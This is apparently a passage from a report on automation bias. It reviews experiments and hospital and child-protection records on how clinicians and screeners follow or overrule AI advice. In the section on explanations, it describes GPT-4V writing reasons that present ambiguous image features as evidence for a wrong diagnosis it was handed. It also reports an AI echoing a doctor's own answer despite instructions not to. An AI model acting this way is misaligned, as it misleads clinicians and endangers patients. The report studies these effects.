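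Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. On this evidence, physicians are probably about as easily misled by a human expert as by an AI system. They can still have automation bias even if they also give their colleagues' advice too much weight. AI errors can also spread more widely than a consultant's, because one faulty model can give the same bad advice on every ward in a hospital.

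The objection matters more when choosing a remedy. Teaching staff about the peculiar ways AI fails makes most sense if they treat machines differently from people. If they have trouble resisting any plausible error, a hospital may gain more from letting fewer errors reach them or making those errors easier to catch.

### Doubting the advice, and learning from results

Most of these experiments tested doctors. An exception is a pilot study by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), whose 68 participants included 59 registered nurses. Each participant read 21 short cases with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. The AI output was deliberately wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale.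 They then learned whether it was correct, and gained 10 points for a good decision or lost 10 for a bad one.

Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones. Yet they rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 of a point lower than in the correct ones, after adjustment for other factors. The first error came after four correct recommendations. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 at that error, but 16 of the 34 participants still accepted the recommendation.

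This does not prove that anyone accepted advice they personally distrusted. The doubters may have been the people who rejected it, and a drop of 0.8 still left typical trust near the middle of the scale. But the result fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, so a hospital cannot assume that staff who report scepticism about a tool will reject its errors.

The exact figure of half deserves less weight. Participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their professional licences. The researchers also counted 50 decisions that ran out of time as rejections. Excluding those decisions raises the acceptance rate for wrong advice to 52%. More seriously, nurses do not usually make diagnoses like these alone.

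Real staff are also seldom told whether the AI was right, and have to work it out from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors could do that. In the first experiment, 105 doctors saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

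The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it under either label. Doctors nevertheless treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving averages of 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

By following the labels, the doctors produced evidence that seemed to confirm them. At those treatment rates, a typical doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more people in the first group had received a drug that worked. To find the mistake, the doctor would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients, rather than roughly tally all the recoveries in each group.

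In the second experiment, with 118 new doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. Total recoveries were now equal under the two labels, but a typical doctor would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in the first group and only eight in the second, and could easily have credited the drug for those recoveries.

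Vinas and colleagues concede that the doctors may have been reasonable to defer to the labels, since they knew nothing else about the disease. The researchers also never told the doctors whether anyone had validated the AI. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection applies again. In an earlier version of the experiment with members of the public, the researchers did not present the labels as the work of an AI, and they got much the same result. The problem seems to be that people have difficulty learning from evidence their own decisions have shaped. This should concern hospitals that expect staff to notice, without help, when a prediction tool has stopped working.

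### Dermatologists who kept their own answers

Some doctors rarely change their answers after seeing AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 sets of skin-lesion images as benign or malignant, and let them revise each answer after seeing the AI's advice. When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it in 487 of 569 cases. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point with the advice.

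The dermatologists made more errors by under-relying on the AI than by over-relying on it. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 1,245 times, and gave up a correct answer after wrong advice 82 times. A hospital that bought this tool and guarded only against automation bias would have missed the more common error.

Choudhury and colleagues suggest that their results differ because the dermatologists were specialists doing image work. But specialism cannot be the whole explanation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues found much heavier reliance among 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. The doctors answered written questions, then saw a language model's answer with links to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

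| Experiment | Task | Wrong at first, then adopted correct advice | Right at first, then resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Skin images | 10% | 86% |
| Hedman and colleagues | Eardrum images | 51% | 46% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Written dermatology questions | 64% | 65% |

The dermatologists in Küper's experiment were the best at resisting bad advice, but only by ignoring nearly all the good advice too. The doctors in Chanda's experiment were better than Hedman's participants at both rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice, so people can reduce one kind of error without making more of the other. Some combinations of task, tool and user make it easier to tell good advice from bad.

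The sources the AI cites may be part of the reason. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether these sources supported the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and no source seemed to support it, doctors who had started with the correct answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept the correct one in only 8 of 23. Apparent support from a citation therefore made the AI's errors more convincing, though the numbers are small and doctors already inclined to agree with the AI may have been more likely to see support in the sources.

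### How far experience protects

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their junior colleagues. Küper's dermatologists also relied on the AI less the more experienced they were, but much of the advice they rejected was correct. A senior doctor who ignores the AI avoids its mistakes without detecting them.

Hedman and colleagues concluded that less experienced doctors were more often misled, but their figures for the three images with wrong advice are less clear. Scores fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, from 40% to 24% among those with five years or less, and from 35% to 17% among students. The most experienced doctors lost at least as many points as the other groups, and their final score was higher because they started from a higher one.

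In Leroy, Lee and colleagues, *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), 21 clinicians judged whether children had autism from their records. When the AI was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. But the reported percentages imply that these figures come from four decisions by trainees and six by trained clinicians, so one trainee changing one answer would have turned 0% into 25%.

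Experience probably helps mainly because experienced people know more and so have a better answer of their own to defend. That is a reason for employers to avoid making their newest staff the sole reviewers of an AI output. Senior staff still need the safeguards, because even the very experienced radiologists fell below 50% accuracy when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

### Checking a draft

In all these experiments, people had to answer a defined question. Biro and colleagues (2025) instead studied how workers check a draft, by planting errors in replies to patients' messages. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained a factual mistake or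 a potentially harmful omission.

*AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (Epocrates, 2025) reports that seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35–45%) sent faulty drafts without editing them. Between 13 and 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, so several must have edited a draft but left the problem in it. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

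*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit AI drafts before sending them. Counting these edits would not show how many errors got through, because a doctor can rewrite the greeting and still miss a wrong dose.

A recommendation usually contains one main claim, which a doctor can compare with her own view of the case. A draft may contain 20 claims, none of them marked as doubtful. Even if each has a 99% chance of being right, about 18% of such drafts will contain at least one mistake. The doctor probably hasn't composed her own version, so she has nothing to compare the draft with as she reads. A sentence giving the wrong dose can be as fluent as one giving the right dose, and she will find the error only by opening the patient's record.

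A doctor who checks every sentence of an AI draft has done much of the work of writing the reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves, based on research on 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. A draft therefore saves the most time for the doctor who checks it least. An employer that measures only how quickly staff clear their messages will reward doctors for checking less.

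### What the experiments leave out

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most organisations would tolerate. Its advice was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms and 11 of the nurses' 21 cases. Researchers need frequent errors because, at a 2% error rate, 27 radiologists would each have to read hundreds of images to produce enough data.

Any overall score depends strongly on how often the AI is wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, their overall accuracy would be 62% if the AI were wrong in 30% of cases and 77% if it were wrong in 5%. Their actual accuracy at the 5% error rate could be lower, because people who rarely meet an error may stop looking for them.

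Planting frequent AI errors in an experiment can also make sensible behaviour look foolish. Suppose a doctor making a yes-or-no diagnosis is right 75% of the time, an AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI will be right in 86% of cases, so a doctor with no further information should usually defer to it. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, it will be right in just 44% of disagreements, and deferring becomes a mistake. Participants who did not know how many errors the researchers had planted may have deferred out of a habit that would serve them well with a more accurate tool.

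The participants also had no patient in front of them. The nurse whose patient says he feels fine can look at his colour, retake his pulse and ask a colleague. Those checks might catch errors that got past people reading a few lines on a screen. However, she has seven other patients, while the people in these experiments mostly had nobody waiting. Nobody would die, complain or lose a job because of their answers, which may have made them careless, or more willing to disagree with the AI than they would be at work. It is unclear whether these differences make the experimental figures too high or too low.

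Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that measures such as trust, reliance and performance on the AI's own task often fail to capture when a tool is useful to clinicians. A doctor may reject a recommended treatment but take the warning behind it seriously, or accept part of the advice and wait a few hours before acting on the rest. An experiment that only lets participants accept or reject the advice will record neither response. None of these experiments tested social workers, whose cases rarely have an agreed right answer for researchers to score against.

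## Experiments that change how advice is shown and who is held to account

A hospital can decide whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after they form their own. It can also choose a tool that explains its answers, add warnings to the doubtful ones, and decide what managers will hold doctors accountable for. Researchers have tested versions of all these choices, mostly on doctors and students working at a screen.

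### Seeing the AI's answer first or second

The argument for having staff make their own judgement before seeing the AI's is that people tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is known as anchoring. A doctor who has already settled on eczema can compare that diagnosis with the AI's suggestion. If she sees "Lyme disease" before she has looked properly at the rash, she may start looking for signs of it.

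Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this on 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin. The public only had to tell melanoma from an ordinary mole, while the physicians had the much harder task of typing in up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right on 10 of the public's 12 images and on an average of about 9.5 of the physicians' 12. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to answer alone and then again with the AI's help, or to see the AI's answer from the start and then reconsider once it was hidden.

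The order made little difference to final accuracy. After adjustment for other factors, the public were 0.5 percentage points more accurate when they went first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.6), and the physicians were 2.0 points less accurate (−9.1 to 5.0).

Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who gave a wrong answer on every image that the AI got wrong. When the AI's answer came first, this group was larger by an average of 8.4 points among the public and by 19 points among physicians who received the AI's reasons in writing. In Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu said the effect was visible "even among physicians". But neither increase was statistically significant after adjustment. The adjusted increase was 12 points for physicians with written reasons and roughly zero for those who saw only a prediction. Anchoring may well have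 occurred, but the figures are also compatible with no effect.

The measure is also crude because it depends on only two or three images per person, and people can get those wrong without deferring to anyone. Working alone, the physicians put the right diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would still miss two given images 78% of the time, and so could easily count as deferential. This may also partly explain why deferential participants had scored lower before they saw any advice. Xu and colleagues concluded that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. They may be right, but this measure is poor evidence for it because it can count weak diagnosis as deference.

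A trial with 70 American physicians found a slight advantage in seeing the AI's answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its own diagnoses with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary reference sources, 82% when they consulted the AI after answering, and 85% when they saw its answer first. The three-point difference between seeing the AI first and consulting it afterwards could easily be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

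This does not make AI-first the safer order. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's answers, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians working with it, so staying close to its answer was usually a good policy. Having physicians answer first is meant to protect patients in the few cases where the AI is wrong. The trial gives a little evidence about those cases. Among physicians who answered first, consulting the AI lowered the score for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases and improved it in 36%.

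Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI anchored on the doctor's answer. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's 48% of the time when it had received the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it had answered first. This happened even though its instructions told it to disregard what the doctor had written. A doctor who enters her opinion and gets it back may think a second expert has agreed with her.

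An employer could avoid both kinds of anchoring by having the AI analyse the case without the doctor's opinion, then showing her the result only after she has recorded her own. Xu's experiment worked this way when people answered first, because the image classifier never received anyone's answer.

Clinicians probably take longer when they assess a case before seeing the AI's output. In Everett's trial, working in this order added 57 seconds a case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds once the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions. At that rate, a clinic of 12 patients would run about 18 minutes longer. Some outputs also have to come first, such as the alert about the patient on the night shift, which is meant to send the nurse to someone she was not thinking about. Her hospital could ask her to examine him before she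 opens the breakdown of his score, but neither trial tested anything like that.

### Explanations that persuade

Designers often add explanations so that users can tell when an AI is wrong. Xu and colleagues compared four formats. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by GPT-4V, an older language model that can read images. The public's accuracy changed as follows.

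| What people saw | Change when the AI was right (points) | Change when the AI was wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without making them better at judging when to follow it.

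Written reasons still raised overall accuracy the most, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the AI was right on five images in six. On these figures, written reasons would beat the bare prediction on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. An employer that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose written reasons, the format that does the most harm to patients when the AI is wrong.

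One model classified the image, and GPT-4V then received that answer and wrote reasons for it, so the reasons did not record how the first model had reached its answer. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. GPT-4V seldom invented features. It more often presented ambiguous ones as evidence for the answer it had been given, which is hard for a beginner to spot. Citations had a similar effect on the doctors in Chanda's experiment.

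The physicians' accuracy barely changed on images where the AI was wrong, whichever format they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, which they call a "cognitive firewall". But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence for the role of expertise, because the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students after adjustment.

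*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), the university's account of the study, reports that clinicians performed best with a prediction and no explanation. Physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written reasons. That difference is not statistically significant, as *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) notes, so a hospital should not remove explanations because of it.

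Written reasons did appear to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 with no AI. This could matter a good deal in a clinic, where how confident doctors are affects whether they treat a patient or ask a colleague.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Accuracy rose 4.4 points above the clinicians' unaided score when they used a standard model with image explanations. It fell 11.3 points below the unaided score when they used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding image explanations did not restore accuracy.

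Those explanations showed what was wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighting was on bone, realise that this made the prediction worthless, and go back to her own reading of the case. That is a lot to expect from someone who is shown a highlighted X-ray and has no training in how models fail.

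Some explanations improve accuracy slightly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions more accurately when the AI's predictions came with explanations than with the predictions alone. The gain was 2.8 percentage points in the published version, and the researchers found no link between its size and a dermatologist's experience. A review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the image areas behind each prediction, but the second gain was small enough to be chance. The reviewers rated only about one in six of the studies they covered as having a low risk of bias.

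An employer might reasonably buy a tool that explains its advice, because explanations can add a few points of accuracy or because staff and patients want reasons. But it has little basis for treating the explanations as a safeguard against the tool's mistakes.

### Warnings about particular answers

A general reminder that AI makes mistakes may not achieve much. The students in Skitka's simulated flights already underestimated their automated aid's accuracy, estimating that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions.

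The trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* therefore combined a general reminder with a warning specific to each case. The same Lahore group had run the earlier trial of AI-trained doctors and planted errors. This time, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate and clinically serious errors. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to see the recommendations either alone or with both the reminder and the warning.

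The first cue was a line at the top of the panel giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, so that doctors would start with realistic expectations. The second was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant it was above that but below 100%, and green meant all three models were 100% confident.

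Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%, and the three models rate a recommendation at 99%, 95% and 70%. The average is 88%, which is below 90%, so the one low rating is enough to turn the doctor's warning light red.

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A gain near the middle of that range would be useful, but one near the bottom would be slight. The researchers tested the two cues together, so we don't know how much each contributed. Skitka's results with students give some reason to think the traffic light helped.

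The traffic light also gives the doctor a second opinion from three AI models. The trial made errors unusually easy for these models to catch, because researchers had written the errors into the recommendations and the models may not have made the same mistakes themselves. ChatGPT's own errors would probably be harder to catch, because models trained on similar material may share them, and one of the three raters was the model that supplied the recommendations. If all three shared a mistake, the doctor would see a green light beside it and could be worse off than with no signal.

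Red lights would also be less reliable on a ward, where far fewer than half the recommendations are wrong. If the signal turned red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of sound ones, about 89% of red lights would be justified in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. On a ward where 5% were wrong, 1,000 recommendations would produce 40 justified red lights and 95 false ones. Only about 30% of red lights would then be justified, and staff could easily learn to ignore them.

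To offer this signal in a real product, a hospital or its supplier would have to run three extra models on every case, pay for them, and wait for the slowest to finish. It would need agreements covering the patient data sent to each model. Someone would have to measure the main model's accuracy on the hospital's own patients, since performance on test datasets may not predict it well, and measure it again whenever a supplier updated any of the models. The hospital would also have to decide what a doctor should do about a red light, including in the middle of the night.

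If the signal proved reliable, the hospital could withhold red recommendations or send them to a second clinician, which would be better than showing the signal to a busy doctor. Both options fit the MHRA's preference for designing hazards out.

### What staff have to answer for

Making people accountable for their work can lead them to check it more carefully, but the effect depends on what they expect to justify. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made groups of students accountable for different aspects of a simulated flying task. Students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have the same benefit. This is a reason for employers to review the accuracy of staff's decisions rather than count how many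 they complete.

A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with help from an automated aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

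Professionals may respond less than students to being held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Feeling accountable may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots, nurses and doctors already know that lives depend on their work, so another leaflet telling registered professionals that they are responsible for their decisions is unlikely to change much.

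Accountability can also only help people who have a way to check the output. Skitka's students could check their gauges, but a social worker who reviews a draft days after a visit, when the recording is no longer available, may feel accountable and still have nothing to check the draft against.

The experimenters held people accountable for accuracy, whichever answer they gave. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to account for a decision only after it has gone badly, to someone who already knows the outcome.

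### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules an AI

In a 2025 experiment, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether an AI had also examined the image and whether it had found the abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

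According to *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology AI, 72.9% of the mock jurors held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed when the AI had flagged it, compared with 50.0% when the AI had also missed it. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%, again with the radiologist making the same mistake in both versions.

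Jurors can reasonably blame a radiologist more for missing a bleed after an AI flagged it. But they see only the case where the warning was right, not the false alarms the radiologist correctly dismissed that month. When the researchers told jurors that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for the missed bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. A hospital that records how often its own tool is wrong would therefore help protect staff who overrule it for good reason.

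Without such records, following the AI can be safer for the radiologist even when it is worse for her patients. Suppose that over several years she meets 1,000 flags that look to her like false alarms, and she is right about 990 of them. If she dismisses them all, she misses a bleed in 10 patients, and in each case a lawyer can tell the jury that the AI flagged it. If she acts on them all, 990 people have unnecessary follow-up, but few of them will sue. Acting on every flag may be justified if the follow-up is a repeat scan, but it could do more harm than good if the follow-up is a treatment with serious side effects. Even then, her legal risk would give her a reason to act on them all.

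When the AI finds nothing, a radiologist who suspects a bleed still has a strong reason to report it, because half the jurors would blame her for missing a bleed that the AI also missed. The experiment therefore suggests more pressure to act on flags than to agree with every output. A child protection worker could be in a worse position, since both removing a child and leaving the child at home can lead to serious harm. Agreeing with a risk score might protect her after either decision, though the jurors did not judge a case like hers.

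Employers can unintentionally make this pressure worse. If staff can accept a recommendation with one click but must give a written reason to override it, overriding takes longer and leaves a record that a lawyer could later find. Asking staff to explain a sample of acceptances too would make the two choices more equal and help managers understand how staff use the tool.

Members of the same team have since tested whether the workflow affects blame. In Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had used AI and missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. With about 150 jurors in each group, the true difference is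 probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, said hospitals could use such findings when deciding "whether to direct your doctors to follow a certain workflow".

Jurors gave credit for the second look even though it had missed the bleed. A hospital that adopts double reading to reduce its legal risk might therefore get hurried second readings that satisfy a jury but catch very little.

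These mock jurors read short descriptions of a case, whereas a real jury would hear expert witnesses and deliberate. The results also apply more directly to the United States than to England, where judges decide clinical negligence claims and NHS trusts pay the damages. English staff may still respond to similar pressure if they expect a disciplinary panel to reason as the jurors did. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein cautions that public perceptions of AI are "evolving quickly along with the technology".

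### How doctors judge colleagues who use AI

Other clinicians' opinions can push a doctor in the opposite direction. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making*, asked practising clinicians to rate a physician described in one of three ways. They rated the physician's clinical skill lowest when he relied on generative AI as his main decision-making tool, higher when he used it to verify his own conclusion, and highest when he did not use it.

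A doctor who worries about how both lawyers and colleagues will judge her can easily follow the AI and not mention it. Her decision then matches the AI's advice if a lawyer reviews the case, and her colleagues think the decision was her own. But her employer cannot learn whether the tool influenced her, and the next clinician to read the notes cannot tell which parts to check. A hospital that wants honest records of AI use has to make admitting to it respectable, for instance by having senior doctors say openly when they consulted the AI and when they disagreed with it.

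### How much an employer can rely on these results

The best-supported finding is that explanations did not dependably protect people from an AI's mistakes, which separate teams found using different kinds of explanation. The effect of an AI's involvement on mock jurors also looks solid, at least for American radiology, although the evidence comes largely from one group of researchers.

The evidence for the traffic-light warning comes from one trial with 72 doctors and planted errors, so a hospital should test the warning on its own tool's real mistakes before relying on it. Holding people accountable for accuracy worked with students, but imposing accountability on pilots did not. Asking staff to commit to an answer before they see the AI's has a sensible rationale, and neither trial found that it clearly lowered overall accuracy. But neither showed that it reduces errors when the AI is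 wrong, and in one of them doctors made better final decisions when they saw the AI's answer first. Asking staff to answer first makes most sense where the AI is often wrong and the worker knows enough about the case to form a view worth recording.

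## Records of how often staff follow or overrule AI

Each alert the night-shift nurse receives can leave an entry in the hospital's computer system. A good entry includes the score, the threshold in force, who opened the alert and when, what she decided, and perhaps a reason picked from a menu. A manager with enough entries can calculate a follow rate, the share of outputs that staff acted on, and compare it across wards or months. These logs have an advantage over the experiments because they cover decisions about real people, made while the AI was making its ordinary mistakes.

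A log does not record what the worker thought. If she followed an alert, she may have reached the same view herself, had doubts but followed it anyway, or never looked at the patient, so a followed alert is as ambiguous as a dismissed one. Records of how long an alert was open help a little, because one second is too short to consider it. But a log can also count outputs that nobody saw, such as the unprinted medical histories that Reinmund and colleagues mention.

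Some of the most closely studied logs come from the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh.

### How a hotline call becomes a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every allegation of child abuse, so staff have discretion only over the other reports, roughly four in five, which mostly concern neglect. A call screener takes the details, identifies the people in the household, and matches their names against county records of earlier referrals, court cases, jail and other services. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county introduced in August 2016. For each child, the tool estimates the risk that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, and converts it to a score from 1 to 20. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

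*Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) describes the rules that turn some scores into default decisions.

| Score and household | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child aged 16 or under | "High-risk protocol", with no number | Investigate |
| 12 or lower, with every child aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", with no number | Do not investigate |
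| Any other combination | The number | None |

Supervisors may override either default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk case without an investigation. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so her findings are a partly independent check on the screening decision.

Supervisors override the defaults "regularly", according to a research review by Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), but the measured rate depends on the dates covered and on which referrals the analyst leaves out. The department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a 61% agreement rate for referrals marked for automatic investigation between December 2016 and November 2018. The 2024 review cites earlier research in which supervisors overrode only about a quarter of the defaults.

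### When the scores were wrong

During the tool's first months, a fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, so some screeners saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared staff's decisions with both the displayed score and the correct one.

Screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the scores they saw. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners chose to investigate almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher than the one shown, and about 30% of the other families. Among the families investigated in that range, investigators later opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the screeners had good reasons for their choices.

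Staff were less successful at overruling scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families the tool marked for "mandatory" investigation, and 57% of those it had marked by mistake. But most of the score errors were small, so the correct scores for many of these families were probably just below the cut-off, and investigating them may have been reasonable.

Screeners could have achieved these results without noticing the fault, by ignoring the score and reading the family's history, which was still correct in the county's records. At least some staff did use the scores. After the tool was introduced, the share of families in the mandatory range that they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, while the share of all families investigated stayed at about 45%. But the log doesn't show whether a screener who went against a score had considered it or ignored it.

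These workers handled wrong outputs better than most clinicians in the experiments. They could see the records behind the score, and they had learned to screen calls without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues asked whether people who started the job after the tool was introduced would do as well.

### What a default changes

In November 2018 the county replaced the original model and introduced the high-risk and low-risk protocols. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared decisions made under a later version with decisions made before the county had any tool, using the same scoring method for both periods.

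| Group | Investigated before any tool | Investigated with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol (default: do not investigate) | 31% | 19% |
| High score, but no protocol (no default) | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol (default: investigate) | 51% | 82% |

Families with high scores but no default to investigate had almost the same chance of being investigated as before. The large increase was among families who would be investigated unless a supervisor intervened. Even after adjustment for other differences, the investigation rate in the high-risk group rose from 56% to 77%. The default probably changed staff decisions more than the score did.

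Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of other changes. The county had changed how it handled new reports about families it was already working with, and the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the later period.

A score without a default had a weaker effect in a large county in the western United States. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared morning meetings, where screening teams could see scores, with afternoon meetings, where a technical limitation prevented it. Having the score made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk reports but made no clear difference to higher-risk ones, and the effect faded over time.

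An employer that wants staff to follow an AI output more often can therefore make following it the default. The Allegheny data only partly show whether this improves decisions. When staff overrode the high-risk default and did not investigate, 2.8% of the children were removed from home within 180 days, compared with 9.3% of those they did investigate. Supervisors may have been good at choosing which families not to investigate, but children are also less likely to be removed when nobody investigates, whatever is happening at home.

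### Racial differences between the tool and the workers

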